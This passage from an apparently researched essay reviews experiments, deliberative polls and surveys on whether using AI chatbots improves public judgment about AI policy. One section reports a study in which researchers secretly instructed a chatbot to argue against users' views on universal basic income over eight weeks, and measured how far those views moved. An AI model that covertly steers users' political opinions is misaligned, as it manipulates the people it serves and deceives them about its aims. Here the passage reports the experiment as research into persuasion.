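Yet they also wanted the government to do more for workers. Support rose most clearly for offering training to anyone who wants to improve their skills. *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), the version of the study published in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, emphasises this result. The researchers suggest that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from it themselves but worried about others who might not. If so, half an hour of office work with ChatGPT led some of them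 to think about other people's jobs, which is better evidence that they learned something than their approval of the product.

The drop in support for limits is harder to interpret. Editing an email with ChatGPT shows people that it edits emails well, but teaches them little about fraud, surveillance or weapons, which are among the reasons a government might limit some forms of AI. A defender of Premise 2 could reply that people in 2023 had read a lot of alarming commentary, and that it was sensible to be less alarmed after seeing how ordinary ChatGPT was. Both explanations fit the figures. The researchers would have needed to test what people knew to choose between them, but their questions afterwards covered job risk, attitudes, social policy, political orientation and policy priorities. Whether such a shift reflects learning or only familiarity matters a great deal for Premise 4.

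Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring knowledge in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. In April 2023, when many people had never used a generative chatbot, they had some of their 220 participants hold a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5 and compared them with the rest. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more likely to enjoy it, but also gave them a more critical and realistic picture of its abilities. This is the strongest support for the weak form of Premise 2 from these experiments, although it concerns a single chatbot.

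Participants who had talked to the chatbot were also less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

In *Use matters* (2025), Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski reached a less encouraging result about understanding. Their participants used ChatGPT in three 20-minute laboratory sessions, and the researchers varied how they used it. Use by itself increased acceptance of AI, most of all when participants explored the system with guidance instead of using it to get something done. Guided exploration also encouraged what the researchers call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all major problems, and uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do in future.

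In this experiment, guided exploration made people more credulous about the future, even though it sounds more educational than asking a chatbot to edit an email. This complicates any plan to inform the public through a few hours of supervised use. The result probably depends heavily on the guide. A session built around the system's mistakes might have had the opposite effect. Flaßhoff and colleagues' central finding, that the effect of use varies with the kind of use, gives some reason to expect this.

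### Use over weeks and years

When OpenAI wrote of society and AI co-evolving, it had in mind a process longer than half an hour of use. Few studies of longer use have a proper comparison group.

In the two-year Danish panel, among people who were unsure about AI in healthcare in 2022, 29% of those who went on to use ChatGPT came to think the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of those who did not. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, Isaksen and colleagues estimated that the odds of this change were about three times as high among users. Users who already had an opinion were also much less likely to switch to "don't know". But the researchers found no evidence that ChatGPT made people who already had an opinion more positive or more sceptical.

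If using ChatGPT had any effect, it seems mainly to have made opinions firmer. Over the two years, both users and non-users became less favourable towards AI in healthcare. The share who saw mainly risks rose from 2.7% to 7.2% among users and from 3.5% to 6.6% among non-users. The gap between the groups could stay at 26 points, even though unsure users were more likely than unsure non-users to become favourable, because more users had started out favourable and so more of them could become less favourable.

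Even the effect on firmness is uncertain, because participants were not assigned to use ChatGPT, and those curious enough to try it may also have read more about AI. Only 13% of the users said they used it often. The participants were 65 years old on average, and the original survey's sampling method meant that about half had diabetes.

In 2025 the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees training and eight weeks with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) analysed answers from 124 of them before and after. On average, the employees found Copilot less useful than they had expected. Concerns about accuracy and privacy became less common, and concerns about jobs and skills more common.

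Individual views moved in both directions. Of those who had started as sceptics, 40% became cautiously positive, while 68% of the initial "champions" became less enthusiastic. Experience may have moderated both groups' views, but people who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not rule out this explanation. The fall in average usefulness is better evidence of learning, because a drift from both extremes towards the middle would not by itself explain it.

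Experience can also make people more hostile. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters as image generators arrived in their field. In 2021 they knew something about how generative AI worked but almost never used it. As they learned more and began to experiment, they became less willing to learn to use it well and worried more about losing their individual style and shrinking demand for their work. Other people's use of image generators threatened their income whether or not they used one themselves, so they were learning from the market as well as from the software. An experiment that gives one person a chatbot for half an hour leaves out this kind of experience, which is much of what a society learns from public release.

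The largest recent experiment on prolonged use had a different purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid American voters to use it for three months. During the first four weeks, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Everyone was using the assistant at that stage, so there was no comparison group, but people seem to have grown somewhat more comfortable with it.

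The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the users to groups. For eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over more than 92,000 sessions, this moved views by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's opinion moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

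This is mostly because people had other things to talk about. Even after Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to the service's home page, 40% of the group with the secretly instructed assistant never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. The same problem probably applies to Premise 2, although that concerns AI regulation rather than basic income. People may use assistants for months to plan trips and write code without ever asking how the law should treat AI.

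### Why the results differ

Margalit and Raviv found that using AI had no effect on people's views about policy, while Haslberger and colleagues found that it made people less willing to support limits. Both results can be right because the experiments gave people different experiences and asked different questions.

The most important difference between the experiments is who had the power. Margalit and Raviv's workers were subject to an algorithm's decision, and the algorithm did nothing for them that a person could not have done. Haslberger's participants had a tool that helped them with their work, and most rated it useful. The questions also differed. Haslberger's participants were asked about AI in general, whereas the workers were asked whether a machine should replace an official in particular decisions, some of which could deprive a person of their liberty. A pleasant half-hour with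 ChatGPT is more likely to affect someone's view of AI in general than their view on whether a machine should decide parole.

The timing of the questions, and whether participants could see their connection to the AI task, may also have mattered. Haslberger and colleagues asked their questions at the end of the same survey, when the experience was fresh and the connection was obvious. Margalit and Raviv waited days and hid the connection. Delay alone does not explain the difference in results, because Margalit and Raviv also found no effect of experience immediately after the task. Still, nobody knows how much of the shift among ChatGPT users would have lasted a week.

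Schmidt and colleagues found that fear of AI did not fall in abstract areas, which also appears to conflict with the drop Haslberger found in the belief that AI threatens humanity. Sample size may explain the difference. An experiment with 220 people split between two groups would usually miss a shift of 7 to 10 percentage points, so the lack of a detectable effect in the smaller study is poor evidence that there was none.

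All three experiments took place between February and July 2023, when talking to a chatbot was still a novelty. Haslberger and his colleagues expect their result to become outdated. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), they think people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. Researchers running a similar experiment today would struggle to find participants who had never used a chatbot, so they would have to measure how a little more use affects people already used to it.

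*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) helps to separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of what people discuss with it. The researchers assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six leading chatbots. Three quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Half the policy topics concerned chatbots themselves, including how human-like they should be and which sources they should rely on. The researchers included the travel group partly because they thought just talking to a chatbot might teach people something about AI and so change their opinions on the chatbot topics.

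They compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. People who discussed the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as the poll participants, both on chatbots and on subjects such as taxation and voting. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. Both groups had used the same chatbots, so the shift came from discussing the issue. A travel conversation is short, and longer use might teach people more. Still, the result fits Margalit and Raviv's finding that information about AI changed people's views when experience with it did not.

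Whether people learn about AI from a briefing or from using it matters for democracy. The organisers of a briefing can present benefits and risks in whatever proportion they think fair. Users of a commercial chatbot mostly see what it can do for them, because its makers designed it for that. They do not see the phishing email that someone else wrote with the same model. If people learn about AI only from their own use, the evidence they see is skewed in the product's favour.

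### From personal use to public policy

Premise 3 requires lessons from today's systems to carry over to future ones. For that to happen, people must first form a view about policy from their own use of AI, and then extend their view of present systems to future systems. The experiments test the first step reasonably well but barely test the second.

The first step is to generalise from a personal experience of AI to a view about policy, and people do this unevenly. The workers in Margalit and Raviv's study did not generalise at all, and the researchers offer three possible reasons. People may struggle to connect a personal encounter with a question about government. They may see the connection but think that policy should depend on how AI affects society rather than on how it affected them. Or experience may carry over only to closely similar cases, so that someone rejected by a hiring algorithm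 turns against hiring algorithms in government but not against algorithms that allocate street lighting.

These explanations have different implications for early release. If people cannot make the connection, they will not learn from their experience unless someone helps them, and Margalit and Raviv suggest teaching citizens how to learn about AI's abilities and risks from their own encounters with it. If people deliberately set their experience aside because they do not think their own case should decide the matter, they are being good citizens, but release will not improve their judgment much. The third explanation fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that the reduction in fear extended to medicine but not to more speculative uses. If it is correct, people's use of AI could inform rules for the applications they encounter, such as tutoring or customer service.

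In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI, and their preferences about whom to confide in shifted from humans towards AI only if the conversations were personal. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI companions could therefore learn from people who have used one, but probably not from people who have used AI only for tasks such as spreadsheets.

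Haslberger's participants generalised much further, from three office tasks to the future of humanity. This is a problem for Premise 3, which requires the lessons people draw to be sound as well as far-reaching. Anyone who watched ChatGPT edit an email in July 2023 and decided that AI was no serious threat was judging all AI by a system far less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than three years later. That conclusion may turn out to be right, but ChatGPT's editing gave them no reason to believe it. Flaßhoff and colleagues found the opposite mistake in people who had spent an hour with a current system, an uncritical faith in what future systems will do.

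These experiments also did not test AI agents, which Altman wanted people to get a feel for. Participants used chatbots and office assistants, which answer a request and wait for the next one. People who delegate a week's work to an agent could learn things they would not learn from a conversation, such as how hard it is to check work they did not watch being done. That would be relevant to rules about human oversight, and the weak form of Premise 2 is most plausible for lessons of this sort.

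Haslberger has designed a larger comparison of information and experience, with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes one set of videos that presents experts' economic predictions and another that simulates an encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor. Both sets have positive and negative versions, so the experiment can show whether people learn as much from a bad encounter as from a good one. But watching a video of an encounter is closer to hearing about AI than to using it. A direct test of Premise 2 would randomly assign people to use an agent for several months, receive a balanced briefing, do both, or do neither. It would then ask all of them to predict where the agent would fail and what a proposed rule would do about it.

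## Whether people can deliberate about a technology they have not used

According to the strong form of Premise 2, people cannot judge a technology until they have used it. If so, a group discussing a technology nobody has used should produce little more than guesses. Researchers have convened several such groups, on AI and on other technologies, and the results give some idea of how well people can judge a technology from explanation and argument alone.

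### Judging geoengineering before anyone had tried it

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. One proposal is to put particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports on workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham where 32 people discussed this idea over a day and a half. Recruiters had told them only that the subject was responses to climate change, and few had heard of geoengineering. Nobody had ever cooled the planet this way, so the participants could not draw on anyone's experience of it.

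The workshops contributed to a real funding decision. A British research project called SPICE wanted to fly a balloon holding up a one-kilometre pipe and pump water through it, to learn how a 20-kilometre version for spraying particles might behave. The UK's research councils held back the money until a panel had reviewed the trial, and they wanted the panel to know what informed members of the public thought. Participants spent the first day on climate change and four kinds of geoengineering. On the second day they heard about the balloon, wrote their own questions and put them to an engineer from the project.

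Almost all of them were willing to let the trial go ahead, as long as it was safe and the researchers were open about it, but very few were comfortable with using the particles. Pidgeon and colleagues call this willingness to allow the trial "reluctant acceptance" and warn against treating it as support for geoengineering.

Some of the participants' questions came from a lack of knowledge. A few remembered the Hindenburg airship and asked whether the gas in the balloon would burn. The design used helium, which doesn't burn, so an engineer could answer in a sentence. Other questions were much harder, such as how a test at one kilometre could show what would happen at twenty, where the temperature and other conditions are different. One participant thought it wasteful to build a delivery system before knowing whether the particles would work. Many wanted work on international rules to begin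 before the research went further. Within two days, and without having used the technology, participants had raised the same doubt about scaling up that critics of early release raise about Premise 3.

In June 2011 the panel decided that the trial had met the test of public engagement but asked the team for more work on other points. SPICE cancelled the trial a year later, mainly because of difficulties over a patent application for the pipe. Patents had hardly come up in the workshops, though several participants had said without prompting that they distrusted commercial involvement.

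We can't tell from thirty-two people what share of the British public would agree with them. But the strong form of Premise 2 is a claim about what people are unable to do, so a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it. The weak form could still be true, because people who lived under an altered sky might come to care about something that nobody in Norwich thought of.

### How a deliberative poll works

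Organisers who want to know what a whole population would conclude need a larger and more representative group. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling for this purpose in the 1980s. Hewitt and colleagues note that participants often learn a measurable amount and that their average opinion often changes substantially.

The Meta Community Forum of October 2023, on how AI chatbots should treat their users, is the largest deliberative poll discussed here. Meta, which owns Facebook, ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The forum followed the usual steps. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

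YouGov surveyed about 4,000 adults in each of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions. Of the 5,476 who said yes, the organisers invited 3,974 and put the other 1,502 in a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a later analysis that includes the forum's data, describes the assignment as random.

Those who accepted received briefing material with arguments for and against 38 policy proposals. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants and intervened if anyone became abusive. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone. After the weekend, participants answered the original survey again.

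The control group answered both surveys and did nothing in between. This matters because people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as a story in the news or simply having thought about the question once before. Researchers therefore subtract the change among controls from the change among participants:

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

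On a scale from 0 to 10, German participants' support for making chatbots as human-like as possible without telling users they are talking to a chatbot fell from 2.76 to 2.07. This may not be an effect of deliberation, because support among the German controls also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02, and the difference between the two changes was too small to distinguish from chance. In Spain, participants' support for human-like chatbots whose users know what they are talking to rose from 5.38 to 6.27, while the controls' support rose only from 5.35 to 5.55. The weekend therefore seems to have raised support among the Spanish participants by about 0.7 points.

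The control group got no briefing, discussion or experts, so a comparison of this kind cannot show which part of the event made the difference. The two groups are also less comparable than random assignment suggests, because 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. People who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may differ from people who fill in a survey. In Germany the two groups already differed on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, though never by much more than a point.

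### Users and non-users in the Meta forum

Around 60% of the forum's 1,545 participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot beforehand, and roughly 600 had not. Both groups discussed the same proposals, so comparing their answers can show whether inexperience led people to different conclusions.

| Country | Participants | Controls | Had used a chatbot before | Had used one afterwards | Proposals on which opinion shifted significantly more than among controls |
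|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 62.0% | 74.3% | 7 |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 64.2% | 73.6% | 11 |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 59.5% | 71.3% | 4 |

Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly held similar views and changed them in the same direction. Where they differed, non-users were usually more cautious, for instance about letting chatbots say things that some people find offensive. Discussion generally narrowed the gaps as each side moved towards the other. One exception was in Brazil, where non-users withdrew support for offensive chatbots during the weekend, and this became the widest gap between the two groups there.

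American users and non-users disagreed most. Before the discussions, users were about 20 percentage points more favourable than non-users to human-like chatbots. They were also 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots to help with their human relationships, and to letting people use them however they like, including for romantic relationships. These gaps narrowed only slightly.

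This gives some support to the weak form of Premise 2, because the widest gaps between users and non-users concerned intimacy, where Paul's argument about experience is most plausible. But age could explain much of the pattern. Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older ones to nearly the same proposals about relationships. If younger people were also more likely to have used a chatbot, the gaps between users and non-users partly reflect age. Chang and colleagues looked at one characteristic at a time, so their figures can't separate the effect of chatbot use from that of age.

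Participants also drew distinctions between proposals that sound alike. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, they turned against letting chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user, but became more favourable to the practice if the user knows about it and can see and delete the history. A general change in attitude towards AI would not produce shifts in opposite directions. The shift against undisclosed use in Brazil was 1.1 points greater than among controls, the largest in the forum.

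Other results are less impressive. With 36 proposals and the usual statistical threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant shifts per country, and the United States had only four. Knowledge also improved only modestly. Before the event, between 13% and 28% of participants, depending on the country, knew what kind of data companies use to train large language models. After a weekend of briefings and experts, the range was 21% to 41%, so most participants in every country still could not answer this basic question.

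The forum is also an imperfect test of deliberation without use, because some participants tried a chatbot for the first time during the study. The share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so between a fifth and a third of the earlier non-users had become users by the second survey. Chang and colleagues attribute this to curiosity about the subject. Their new experience makes the convergence between users and non-users harder to interpret, since some people counted as non-users at the start had used a chatbot by the end. It also suggests that inviting people to deliberate about a product can itself lead them to try it, at least when the product is already available.

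### A Norwegian poll before ChatGPT

A poll in Norway avoided most of this problem because it ran in June and September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people whether public agencies should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, whom to release on parole, and which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work. Arnesen, in *Enhancing public sector AI*, also notes that Norway's public sector was not yet using AI in decisions that directly affected individuals, so nobody taking part had been subject to such systems.

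The researchers drew 24,001 names at random from the national population register, and 207 people took part in a five-hour online event. Of these, 118 discussed AI and 89 discussed carbon capture and storage. The carbon capture group is a better control group than Meta's because its members also read briefings, talked in groups and questioned experts. Any difference between the two groups therefore comes from the subject they discussed rather than from being consulted.

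People who discussed AI became more favourable to all three uses. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports increases of 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the controls. Average support for AI in parole decisions rose from slightly below neutral to between neutral and mild support. The other two uses ended with mild support. Participants also rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, while the controls' ratings barely changed.

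This was a large change for five hours of discussion, and it extended to parole, on which Margalit and Raviv's workers had hardly shifted after reading expert comments. Participants still supported AI less for parole than for the other two uses. It is less clear that they weighed each use on its merits, because support rose by nearly the same amount in all three cases, which would also happen if the discussion had just made people more comfortable with AI. The researchers also measured knowledge by asking participants how much they knew, so their answers show only that they felt better informed.

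### Whether people who know more approve more

Arnesen and colleagues present their result as experimental support for earlier surveys in which people who knew more about AI also viewed it more favourably. The familiarity hypothesis is that people come to support a new technology as they learn about it. If this were true in general, a company could expect both briefings and early release to win people over, and public opposition would seem to result from a temporary lack of information.

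The best-known test of this hypothesis concerned nanotechnology, which means engineering materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Surveys had found that the few Americans who knew much about it tended to like it. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, suspected that this had more to do with who chose to learn about it than with what they learned. In December 2006 they surveyed 1,862 people. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one on possible dangers, such as particles that harm the lungs and invisible devices for spying.

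The balanced information divided people by their values rather than winning them over. The researchers had predicted that it would make people who valued individual freedom and hierarchy see nanotechnology as safer, and people who valued collective responsibility and equality see it as more dangerous. The results strongly confirmed this. The researchers also concluded that familiarity had not caused the favourable views in the earlier surveys. People who liked new technology were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it, much as people who like the idea of AI are quicker to try it.

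Braman and colleagues call the process behind this division cultural cognition. People tend to fit the facts to their values, believing that activities they admire are safe and activities they dislike are dangerous. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a leaflet will produce informed public judgment. But it does not support the strong form of Premise 2, because using a product does not obviously protect people from the same habit. Two people who see a chatbot make the same mistake can consider it minor or proof that the technology is dangerous, depending on what they already thought.

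The Norwegian and American results conflict less than they first appear to. Braman and colleagues gave people two paragraphs to read alone, while Arnesen and colleagues gave participants five hours in which they had to listen to others and could ask experts about their concerns. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that deliberative polls can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, though not on issues that have become symbols of identity. An average can also rise while some groups move apart, so the increase in Norway is compatible with some cultural division. Together, the two studies show that more information does not always mean more support.

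### Colorado's AI law and the forum on AI agents

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which was not yet in force. The act covered predictive algorithms that help make decisions about people, for example in employment, healthcare and housing. People seldom use these systems themselves. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use the systems. The lab's summary does not include their conclusions.

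In May 2026, weeks before its AI law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a lighter one that concentrates on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The participants had therefore deliberated about rules that never took effect. The legislators who replaced the law had no experience of it either. Governments make most of their decisions without such experience, and few people conclude that they should try out every bill first.

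In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab turned to AI agents, which Altman had wanted people to get a feel for. *People Shaping AI* describes the lab's online forum with 503 people in the United States and India, held with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them in medicine and finance, but open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than make assumptions. The lab reported no percentages or control group, so the findings show the direction of opinion but little about its strength.

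People do not need to have used an agent to see why they might want it to get their approval before spending their money. But until they have used one, they may not know whether they would read the twentieth request of the day or click "yes" without looking. If most people click without looking, the approval requirement protects them less than they expected when they asked for it. Someone can learn what they would do by using an agent for a month, and a regulator could learn what most people do by watching a few hundred people use one for that long.

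### Objections to deliberating in advance

Critics of these exercises often say that the organisers determine the result by how they describe the technology, and the history of geoengineering gives this objection some support. *Crafting a public for geoengineering* (Bellamy and Lezaun, 2015) describes the problems of *Experiment Earth?*, a British public dialogue held in 2010. Facilitators often asked participants to imagine a climate emergency, which, according to a later review, "artificially enhanced the acceptability of conducting research". They also called some proposals natural, and compared stratospheric particles to a volcanic eruption when an Icelandic volcano was in the news. Participants then said they preferred natural methods.

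The organisers of later workshops, including those on SPICE, avoided talk of emergencies and naturalness. Pidgeon and colleagues still concede that no framing is entirely neutral, and their results illustrate this. Participants were broadly negative about stratospheric particles at the end of the first day, but became more ambivalent on the second, when the organisers presented the balloon as a small, limited piece of research. A different presentation might have led to a different verdict on the trial.

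The influence of framing is a reason to publish the briefing material, have critics check it, and repeat the deliberation under different organisers. But it does not justify preferring judgments based on use, since a commercial product gives people a skewed picture too. Participants can also question the framing. In the SPICE workshops, they asked why anyone was pursuing stratospheric particle injection at all when countries could cut emissions.

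It is harder to step outside the agenda when a company sets it. None of the twelve topics in the Meta forum was whether companies should release chatbots. Participants could say that a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine, but they were not asked whether Meta should wait a year. The forum is therefore evidence that people can deliberate about rules for a product, but we cannot learn from it whether they would have chosen to have the product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned similar exercises, which Malkin and Alnemr examine in *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*. Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's programme, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public would align AI with what society expects, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". A company that hopes to boost adoption has little reason to ask whether people would prefer to do without its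 product. Rose also lists assemblies named after places rather than companies, including one in Snohomish and panels in Utah, and a public body could put the question of release to a group like that.

Early deliberation has the advantage that fewer people have already taken sides. Some scholars worry that campaigners and lobbyists can distort citizens' discussions, especially in the United States. Pidgeon and colleagues reply that this happens less when a technology is new, because opposing camps have not yet formed. Once hundreds of millions of people use a product and a large industry depends on it, organisers will find it harder to assemble an uncommitted group.

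Opinions about hypothetical products may also not last. A woman who approves of AI in sick-leave decisions after five hours of discussion may change her mind when an algorithm calls her to a meeting. The Norwegian participants answered their final survey on the day of the event, so the poll does not show whether their views lasted. The little evidence on whether opinions last covers the public as a whole. A University of Maryland survey, which gave people arguments for and against regulation before asking for their views, found that 79% wanted decision-making AI programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. Individuals could have changed their minds in both directions without changing the total much.

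Judgments that come with conditions should last longer than a plain yes or no. The SPICE participants approved of the trial but attached conditions about safety, openness and international rules, and the people who discussed agents also asked for safeguards. Officials can check such conditions as the facts come in, so the judgment can survive a surprise that would overturn an unconditional one. Organisers can also make a future product less abstract. For the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen workshop artificial intelligence in public services*, staff wrote three stories about imaginary public services, including a digital companion for pregnant women, and asked people to discuss them.

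Recruiting more people would partly answer the objection about small samples. If half of the 52 Colorado participants favoured a proposal, the true figure among similar people could be from about 36% to 64%. With 202 people the range shrinks to between 43% and 57%, and a national government could easily afford to recruit more. Larger samples would not fix self-selection, which also affects early users of AI. Fewer than one in a hundred of the Norwegians whose names the researchers drew took part. Of those who did, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn, and they were also more likely to have voted. Adjusting the results for age, sex and county made almost no difference, but the adjustment did not cover education or interest in politics.

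### Adding hands-on use to a deliberative poll

Neither the Meta forum nor the Norwegian poll can show how using the technology affects deliberation, because Meta's participants had decided for themselves whether to try a chatbot and the Norwegians had no system to try. To measure that effect, organisers would have to choose at random which participants use the technology before they meet.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment close to this design. Researchers randomly assigned people to reflect on a policy with the help of an AI tool, to reflect on it without one, or to watch an irrelevant video. People from the same condition then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, and 1,173 people in 391 groups completed the study. It is therefore practical to randomise the use of AI before a deliberation, even with several times as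 many people as took part in Norway. But the tool was meant to help people think, and its designers had instructed it to tell anyone who asked for facts to search for them on their own. An experiment on Premise 2 would also make the AI system the subject of the discussion.

Such an experiment could also test whether every participant needs to have used the technology. Stanford's platform already assigns people to discussion groups at random. Organisers could give half the participants an AI agent for a month, then form some groups of only users, some of only non-users, and some of mostly non-users with a few users. Everyone would answer factual questions about the agent after the discussions and again six months later.

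If non-users in the mixed groups did as well as the users, a few hundred citizens with access to a model could inform everyone else, and the public would not need general release to judge it. If only the people who had used the agent gave better answers, and briefings could not bring the others up to their level, supporters of early release would have the evidence for Premise 2 that they now lack.

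## Public opinion and politics since ChatGPT

No experiment has compared releasing AI early with waiting, but researchers have surveys from the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About half of American adults started using chatbots in that period. If supporters of early release are right, people should have come to understand AI better over those years, and governments should have begun to deal with it sooner than they otherwise would have.

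### Opinion before ChatGPT

Americans wanted controls on AI years before ChatGPT was released. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey in 2019 through the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed in June 2018, 82% thought robots, AI or both should be carefully managed. As the center's *General attitudes toward AI* explains, the question came from a 2017 European Union survey, which asked people whether they agreed that robots and AI "require careful management". Europeans had answered in much the same way.

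It is hard to object to careful management of AI, and someone could agree with the statement and still oppose every AI bill. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were more divided on whether to develop AI at all. Among college graduates, 57% were in favour, compared with 29% of people with no more than a high school education. Support was also higher among people with programming experience, at 58%, than among those without, at 31%. These differences and the general wish for control existed years before ChatGPT, so it cannot have created them.

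### Use and concern from 2022 to 2026

The most useful American polling series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked since December 2022 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 52% in early August 2023 and 52% again in the latest wave, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June. A 2021 wave found 37%, but it described AI differently and is not strictly comparable.

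The polling company Ipsos found a similar jump across many countries when it asked people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share who agreed rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level. The 2025 wave covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The list of countries has changed over the years, which could shift the average by a few points, but a 13-point rise that matches Pew's so closely is unlikely to be due to sampling.

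| Percentage of adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who have used ChatGPT (Pew) | – | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| People in the Ipsos countries whom AI products make nervous | 39 | 52 | 50 | 52 | – |

The figures for ChatGPT come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. Pew reworded its question about ChatGPT in 2026. Concern rose by 14 points while fewer than one in five Americans had used ChatGPT, then hardly changed as use more than doubled. Even allowing for the rewording, most of the early rise in concern probably came from what people read and heard about AI. If it had come mainly from their own use, concern and use should have risen together.

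The average is flat, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 29% in 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Younger adults use chatbots much more, so the group with the most experience became more worried, which counts against the view that use simply makes people comfortable with AI. But they may be reacting to the job market rather than to the software. In 2026, 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

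*Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup surveyed 3,007 people online in May 2025. It lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. Quinnipiac University offers no middle answer and asks about people's day-to-day lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 55% of 1,397 respondents expected more harm than good in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. Much of the difference between Gallup's 31% for 2025 and Quinnipiac's 55% for 2026 comes from the questions, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate the fall in public confidence.

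Opinion elsewhere is less gloomy. In the countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, though nervousness also rose slightly. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes the latest global survey, which covered 37 countries and found that awareness of AI was growing but that concern was growing only in some places.

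### Support for regulation

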